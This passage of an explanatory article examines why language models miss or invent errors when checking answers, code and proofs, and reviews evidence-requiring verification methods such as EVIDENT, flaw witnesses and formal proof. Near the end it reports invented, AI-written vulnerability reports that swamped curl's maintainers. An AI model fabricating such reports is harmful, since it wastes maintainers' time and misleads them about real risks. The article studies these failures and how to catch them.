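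Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions, with 30 paraphrases of each. The labels settled at about ten paraphrases, when their chance-corrected agreement with the labels from all 30 was about 0.8. On average, the paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely, so they probably did not reveal it. Adding conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the models could not access the knowledge.

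With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When an added instruction invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the apparent confabulations therefore depended on the instructions as well as on missing knowledge.

### Fourteen methods, re-evaluated

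Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods saw only the original questions. These are average results for the methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty, without the invitation to say "I don't know":

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
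| Errors missed | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Detected errors corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The methods gave their highest scores to responses that Kim and colleagues don't consider hallucinations. The methods missed semantic illusions and confabulations about equally often, but corrected far more of the semantic illusions. When the instructions invited uncertainty, they missed half of the few remaining confabulations. Results varied widely between methods.

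Of the uncertainty signals, those from inside the model detected confabulations best, and uncertainty expressed in words detected them worst. Only methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%. Even these methods corrected more semantic illusions than confabulations, perhaps because the added knowledge often didn't include the missing fact.

The difference in correction rates supports the distinction, but a simpler explanation may be that semantic illusions are easier for the model. If a model answers a question correctly in some wordings, it might also get it right on a second attempt, whatever the method does. Semantic illusions were still hard, since for the median one, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%.

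### Why the test fails for yes-or-no verdicts

Kim and colleagues tested open questions, which a model is unlikely to answer correctly by chance. A checker that chooses between "error" and "no error" can easily be right by chance. Suppose it knows nothing about an item and guesses independently each time, with a 50% chance of being right. The probability that it fails all ten rephrasings is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

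The test would label 99.9% of its mistakes semantic illusions and imply that the checker had the knowledge all along.

The opposite mistake is possible too. A checker that reports an error in everything will reject a correct proof in all ten wordings. The test would label this a confabulation, which suggests missing knowledge, but the cause may be a low threshold for reporting errors.

Repeated checks by a real model aren't independent. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in written explanations of moral judgments about images and had a model check 50 explanations for each type of error, five times each. The model identified missing premises in 28.4% of checks. If the checks had been independent, with the same chance of success on every item, it would have identified about 81% of these errors at least once, but it identified only 42%. It apparently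 missed most of the omissions consistently and caught the others fairly often. All five checks used the same prompt, and rephrasing it might produce more variation.

A better test for checkers would require more than one correct verdict. It could give credit only when the checker locates the error, which would reduce lucky successes but not eliminate them. A checker that picks one of 20 steps at random has a 5% chance of being right each time and a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Requiring a correct explanation would also help.

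Another option is to score the rate of correct verdicts across rephrasings, for both the flawed item and a corrected copy. With ten rephrasings of each, a random guesser would get at least nine right on one version about 1.1% of the time, and on both about 0.01% of the time. A checker that flags everything would score ten on the flawed version and zero on the corrected one. Kim and colleagues calculate such a rate for factual questions, but they do not propose or test using it for checking with corrected copies as controls, which is an inference from this arithmetic.

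### Swaps, hints and deleted sentences

When researchers swapped true but unsupported facts in summaries for false ones, models caught most of the errors they had missed before. The models may have been relying on memory, or they may not have treated true additions as errors. Repeating the swap with two prompts, only one of which says that true but unsupported facts are errors, would separate these explanations.

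Researchers can test whether a model has trouble finding a mistake or fixing it by telling it where the mistake is. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that the models of the time struggled to find logical mistakes, even in unambiguous cases. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks. The models could often do the step correctly, so their main difficulty was noticing that it was wrong.

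*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses three levels of feedback: the correction itself, a description of the problem without the correction, or only a statement that the response is wrong. In one comparison, feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate of successful repairs from 81.7% to 90.9%, so the model could fix most of the planted errors without feedback.

The three levels of hint could help diagnose the cause. If a checker finds the error when told only "that's incorrect", it probably had the necessary knowledge and skill. If it needs the location, it has trouble searching. If it needs the correction itself, it may lack a fact. However, "that's incorrect" could lead the checker to report an error even where there is none, so a researcher would have to give the same hint about correct items and count the false alarms.

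Deleting one sentence from a prompt can give a misleading result if another part of the prompt does the same job. In the severe-weather system, one sentence prevented many false alarms in a sparse prompt but was almost redundant in the full one. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) found a different interaction in a prompt for filtering out false security alerts. The published percentages imply that the full five-element prompt removed 10 of 21 false alerts. Deleting any one of three elements raised this to 11, so each appeared to make the prompt worse, but deleting all three together lowered it to seven.

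A change of verdict after a deletion also doesn't show whether the model's ability or its decision threshold changed, so the test needs both flawed and correct items. Earlier text in a conversation can move the threshold too. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) found fewer false alarms when the context contained a completed check and repair, with no detectable change in ability.

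### When causes mix

The severe-weather experiment changed both the facts available to the model and the prompt. Fadurudeen ran the same cases with and without official alerts, and with a neutral prompt or the system's full prompt:

| | False reassurance during an alert | Any false alarm | False alarm rated moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert data, neutral prompt | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
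| Alert data, neutral prompt | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Alert data, full prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Missing data caused the false reassurance and most of the serious false alarms, since both nearly or completely disappeared when the model received the alerts. Most of the mild false alarms remained until the prompt changed. A researcher who counted every false alarm equally would have concluded that the data hardly mattered. No version of the experiment used the full prompt without the alert data, so the results can't show whether a better prompt would have made up for some of the missing facts.

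Instructions can also affect what looks like a failure of reasoning. In the study by Park and colleagues, a model given a generic prompt caught 31% of the missing premises and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations. A prompt that described the types of error raised detection to 79% with the same false-alarm rate, so the model's ability to tell flawed explanations from sound ones improved (d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.6). A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% but wrongly flagged 50% of the sound explanations. Its d′ was about 1.3, so the additional detections came from a lower threshold for flagging errors. The model could recognize many of the missing premises once the prompt specified that they counted as errors.

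*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) found that models can recognize faulty premises in scientific questions when judging the questions, but often miss them when answering.

Missing facts can look like bad logic as well. Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, asked four models to write proofs about 34 route-planning algorithms. Each proof had to establish an approximation ratio, which limits how much worse the algorithm's route can be than the best one. A ratio of 3/2, for example, means that the route costs at most 50% more. The researchers varied whether the models received the ratio and relevant lemmas from the original paper, and whether the prompt included a general template for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2 judged the proofs:

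| Information supplied | Reasoning score (1–10), no template | Reasoning score, template | Logic errors, no template | Logic errors, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and algorithm only | 3.7 | 3.6 | 272 | 239 |
| Lemmas | 4.9 | 4.8 | 230 | 255 |
| Ratio | 4.2 | 4.4 | 285 | 293 |
| Lemmas and ratio | 5.1 | 5.5 | 222 | 198 |

The lemmas raised the average reasoning score by about 1.2 points, while the template alone made almost no difference, so relevant knowledge mattered more than prompting strategy. When provided without the template, the lemmas also reduced logic errors from 272 to 230. Some of those errors therefore probably occurred because a model lacked a result and tried to reason without it.

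Supplying the lemmas had an inconsistent effect on logic errors, however. With the template, it raised the count from 239 to 255. The models also applied some lemmas without checking whether their conditions held. Extra knowledge can't prevent this reasoning failure and may make it possible.

A lemma also supplies a finished piece of the proof, so the improvement could come from having less reasoning to do as well as from knowing more. The judge was also one of the four models under test. Most importantly for error checking, the models were generating proofs. Checking someone else's proof might depend less on being given lemmas, since the proof itself supplies many of them.

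Yang and colleagues had to remove the names of well-known problems and algorithms because a name alone could prompt a fluent proof, probably recalled from training. This complicates the rephrasing test, because a name can help a model retrieve what it knows even if it adds no information to the question. A model may therefore recall something only when the paraphrase includes the name.

### Diagnosing one missed error

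Suppose a guidebook states, "The hut stands at 3,000 meters, where water boils at 100 °C." At that altitude water boils at about 90 °C. A user asks a model to check the passage and adds, "Ignore small imprecisions." The model reports no error. The following results are invented to show how a diagnosis could work:

| Change | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Add that the boiling point falls about 1 °C per 300 meters | The model reports the error | It lacked the fact or wasn't using it |
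| Rephrase the passage ten times | It locates the error in six versions, and flags none of ten versions that give 90 °C | It has the fact but uses it inconsistently |
| Change 100 °C to 140 °C | It reports an error | The familiar sea-level figure probably misled it |
| Point to the temperature | It corrects 100 °C to 90 °C, and accepts 90 °C in the correct version | It can do the calculation |
| Remove "Ignore small imprecisions" | It still reports no error | That sentence wasn't the cause |

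Most likely, the model has learned how altitude affects boiling but misapplies that knowledge, using the sea-level figure when nothing points to the difference. The rephrasings count against missing knowledge, which would have been a reasonable conclusion from the first test alone. The versions with the correct temperature show that the model wasn't just flagging passages at random.

Other results would have changed the diagnosis. If the model had failed with every wording and succeeded only with the added fact, missing knowledge would have been a more likely cause. If it had known the rule but calculated 97 °C, the cause would have been faulty reasoning. If removing the last sentence had made it report the error, the model would probably have been treating a ten-degree difference as a small imprecision.

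## Requiring evidence for each reported error

A model that reports a fault in a program can also supply an input that makes the program fail. Anyone can then run the program on that input without trusting the model's explanation. Several recent methods for checking code and proofs build on this idea by counting a reported error only if it comes with something testable, such as a failing test, a counterexample or the exact false statement in a proof.

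Such evidence is easier to give for an error than for the absence of one. One failing input proves that a program has an error, but the program could still have one after a thousand successful runs. Safely dismissing a suspected error therefore takes a stronger argument than confirming it.

### Listing obligations before judging

A model can give modest evidence for an error by stating exactly which requirement the work breaks. The audit prompt from Jin and Chen's 2025 study has the model do this in two phases. First, the model lists what the code has to do, including edge cases and constraints. Then it marks each item "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied" and decides whether the code meets all the essential ones.

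The method targets unclear standards by requiring the model to tie every objection to a listed obligation, which should make it less likely to reject a program for breaking a rule that nobody set. The study tested only correct programs. Compared with asking only for a verdict, the prompt reduced false alarms in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on QuixBugs, the false alarm rate fell from 27.5% to 17.5%.

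This method doesn't test the list of obligations. If the model invents an obligation in the first phase, it may then correctly find that the code doesn't meet that obligation. This might be why GPT-4o's false alarms rose on MBPP, where many requirements are a single sentence that doesn't mention the edge cases the prompt asks for.

### Running the original program and the fix

Jin and Chen (2026) added a filter that applies only when a model rejects a program and proposes a fix. The filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

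| Original program | Proposed fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

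The filter cut the five models' average false-alarm rate under the explain-and-fix prompt from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Missed errors rose slightly for four of the five models, because some buggy programs passed the tests. With the filter, GPT-4o rejected 38 correct HumanEval programs instead of 116, but missed three bugs instead of none. At these rates, if one program in ten were buggy, GPT-4o's precision (the share of rejected programs that are buggy) would rise from about 14% to 32%.

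The filter compensates for a model that rejects programs too readily, either because of the prompt or because it made a mistake tracing the code, but it doesn't improve the model's judgment. The fix also matters less than it seems to, because the filter accepts a program that passes its tests even if the fix fails. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the tests, which are close to an answer key on these benchmarks. Programmers who ask a model to review new code seldom have such complete tests. Jin and Chen point out that the tests in QuixBugs are often shallow, and on that benchmark the filter accepted one more buggy program out of 40 for each of four models.

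### Proof before dismissing a warning

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires proof for the opposite verdict, that a warning is false. Its system, EVIDENT, sorts warnings from static analyzers, programs that look for bugs in code without running it. Static analyzers raise many false alarms on large systems, and developers have begun using language models to dismiss them. If the model dismisses a warning about a real bug, developers can miss the bug.

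In one case from Android's sound drivers, a function that copies values into a list with 16 places can write past the end of the list. The warning about this bug looks false because the function first checks that the number of values is at most 16. But it checks the number as a 64-bit integer and then stores it as a 32-bit one. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, then becomes 17 when the computer drops the upper 32 bits. An earlier model-based filter and a manual review had both overlooked this bug.

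EVIDENT handles a warning in four steps:

1. It takes the warning, including the path along which the analyzer believes untrusted data can travel.
2. A language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up what the driver code needs and then calls it. The model may not pick the numeric inputs, which have to cover every value their type allows.
3. Automatic checks test whether the harness has narrowed those inputs, fails to reach the suspicious operation or skips part of the reported path. If a check fails, the model revises the harness.
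4. Frama-C/Eva, a more precise analyzer, calculates which values are possible in the harness. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva rules the error out, and leaves all other warnings for people to inspect.

Li and colleagues used 200 real warnings, of which 160 were false alarms and 40 were confirmed bugs. They compared EVIDENT with BugLens, an earlier filter in which a language model decides, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. All the results in the table are for GPT-5.5:

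| | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT, with inputs chosen by the model and no checks | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, with the final decision left to the model | 98 | 4 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |

After EVIDENT's dismissals, 98 warnings remained, and 41% of them were real bugs, up from 20%. Its overall accuracy was 71.0%, lower than the 73.0% to 76.5% of BugLens and the two versions of Codex, so comparing accuracy alone would have favored systems that hid real bugs.

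When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed four real bugs, even though it had the same harnesses and access to Eva's results. In three of those cases, it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers. Evidence alone therefore did not prevent faulty reasoning, and the system worked better when the analyzer's result was final.

EVIDENT also dismissed no real bugs with three other models, but it removed fewer false alarms (78 to 98). The test included only 40 real bugs, so the true rate of dismissing them could still be as high as about 7%. Li and colleagues tested the checks on the same 200 warnings they had used to develop them, though they developed them with a different model. The checks also can't guarantee that a harness preserves every way of triggering a bug. With GPT-5.5, each attempt cost about $0.50, and each warning took about ten minutes to process.

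### Flaw witnesses in proofs

Nobody can run a proof written in ordinary language, so the evidence has to be a precise claim that a reader can examine. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has a model split a proof into single deductions and write each one out in more detail. The model lists what the deduction takes from the rest of the proof, which outside theorems it uses and what routine background it assumes. It then gives the step one of three labels:

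- **Verified:** the detailed argument is complete, and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source.
- **Flawed:** the model can produce a flaw witness, such as an exact false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem used where its conditions fail.
- **Open:** the model can neither complete the argument nor produce a witness.

When the model labels a step as flawed, the system prompts it again to check whether the witness is a real mathematical error. If the objection is only about wording or an unstated convention, the step becomes open again. The system accepts a proof once every step is verified and rejects it once the model confirms a flaw. It also rejects a proof after five rounds without progress, so a rejection doesn't always come with evidence of an error.

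Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs of research-level results, 11 of them valid. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a checker also had to locate a faulty step. These are averages over three runs:

| | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex, whole proof | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9.0 | 9.0 |
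| Step-level verification with flaw witnesses | 8.0 | 10.0 |

All three simpler checkers accepted one invalid proof, which relied on a false general rule from topology presented as established fact. Sun's method required the model to state the rule exactly and find support for it, which guards against accepting an unfamiliar claim because it sounds right.

The same strictness caused three false alarms, all involving unstated conventions. Two of the rejected proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allow those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive. The third assumed that a certain group was linear, which is also standard in its field. The system accepted this proof when Sun supplied a reference solution and the problem's original conditions, so missing knowledge probably caused that false alarm.

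It is unclear how much the flaw witnesses helped. Plain sentence-by-sentence checking also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, missing one more error but raising one fewer false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a single prompt to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects Gemini's training included material about these problems, which are public. If it didn't, a strong enough model may not need the elaborate procedure.

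### Pseudo-formalization

A checker that reads a long proof all at once can lose track of what an earlier step established. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a model rewrite the proof as blocks, each with explicit premises, a conclusion and a short proof in ordinary language. The model checks the blocks one at a time, assuming any other results a block cites are correct. It then reads all the objections together with a description of how strict to be, and decides which ones count. The researchers can repeat the process several times and reject a proof if any run finds an error.

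One solution to an Olympiad problem shows early on that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. It later wrongly concludes from this that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but has numbers of both signs. The rewritten block put the earlier result next to the step that misused it, and the checker found the error.

On the Olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs, about as many as with a direct prompt, and flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. On 16 research-level proofs in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors in a single run, compared with 54% for a direct prompt. About three-quarters of its reports were right with either method. The gain is about three errors, and GPT-5.5 itself judged which reports matched the mathematicians'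 findings. In 100 research papers with errors that the authors later corrected, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors with either method, even after eight runs.

The rewriting step can introduce mistakes. A model might silently repair a gap in the proof, which would hide a real error, or drop a condition, which would make a correct step look wrong. Barkallah and colleagues include an optional step in which the model compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences. Even if the rewrite is faithful, the model may still misjudge a block.

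### Formal proof

In a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. If the program accepts a model's proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, regardless of gaps or errors in the model's understanding. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the author meant.

For example, (n − 1) + 1 = n is true for every whole number in ordinary arithmetic. But Lean's natural numbers include no negative values, and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for them. When n is 0, the left side equals 1, so the formal statement is false. A model that translated a correct paper this way could report an error that the paper doesn't contain and support it with a valid counterexample to the wrong statement.

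A bad translation can also hide an error. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes to contradict it. If a model accidentally gives a theorem conditions that nothing can satisfy, any conclusion will pass. Similarly, a harness in EVIDENT can miss a bug if it leaves out the inputs that trigger it. In both systems, a reliable program checks the model's translation, which may differ from the original. In their test on research-level proofs, Barkallah and colleagues guard against a related mistake by first checking that the theorem in the proof matches the assigned problem.

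Failing to formalize a proof is only weak evidence that the proof contains an error, because it may depend on results that nobody has yet written in the formal language. Barkallah and colleagues say that existing libraries of formalized results are far from complete for modern research, and that formalizing such work can take months or years of expert effort even with substantial help from AI. Models are getting better at formalizing proofs, but it is still necessary to check what the formal statement means.

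### Invented vulnerability reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have dealt with many invented errors. From April 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, blames invented reports written with AI and a decline in the quality of other reports.

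By July 2025, about a fifth of submissions were invented reports like these. Each report occupied three or four people, perhaps for half an hour and sometimes for up to three hours. Written claims about vulnerabilities had no automated filter. Proposed code changes caused no similar trouble because around 200 automated jobs test each one before a person needs to look at it.

The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and said that it would ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted invented reports. However, according to a press account included in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post about the decision, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In May, Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that Anthropic's Mythos had found a single vulnerability. Anthropic considered the model too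 good at finding security flaws to release publicly at the time.

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an automated service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Each came with a reproducer, which is code or instructions for triggering the problem. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
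| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 91% if any real bug counts as a success, but only 11% if the bug must be a vulnerability. A reproducer shows that a problem occurs, not that it is dangerous, and many of these problems needed conditions that users would rarely or never create. The project had also recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it described.

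An Anthropic researcher had also used the scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included a complete setup for reproducing the attack. Stenberg notes in another post that by November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 87 during the nearly seven years of the reward program.

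Invented reports had almost disappeared by spring 2026, although every recent report involved AI to some extent. Better models, the end of the rewards and the spread of working reproducers could all have contributed, but curl's record doesn't show how much each one did. The maintainers now struggle with the volume of accurate reports, which often run to hundreds of lines. Since October 26, they have asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that others can help assess them.

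### Errors without a test

Many errors can't be checked with an automated test. For example, a summary can mislead through its emphasis, or a report can leave out a risk that readers need to know about. When a requirement is ambiguous, a test enforces only one interpretation, and the model may write the test for the wrong one.

Strictly requiring evidence also discards real errors that the model has noticed but can't demonstrate. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, 20 of which were wrong, the checker reported 18 real errors and 49 false ones. Suppose it can produce convincing evidence for 80% of those real errors and 4% of the false ones. About 14 real errors and two false ones remain. Precision rises from 27% to 88%, but recall falls from 90% to 72%.

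Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the other reports. A programmer with little time might reasonably ignore them, but someone checking a medical device would probably want to see them, labeled as unconfirmed. EVIDENT cautiously keeps every warning it can't disprove. With GPT-5.5, it kept the warnings about all 40 real bugs, but also 58 false alarms that people then had to examine.
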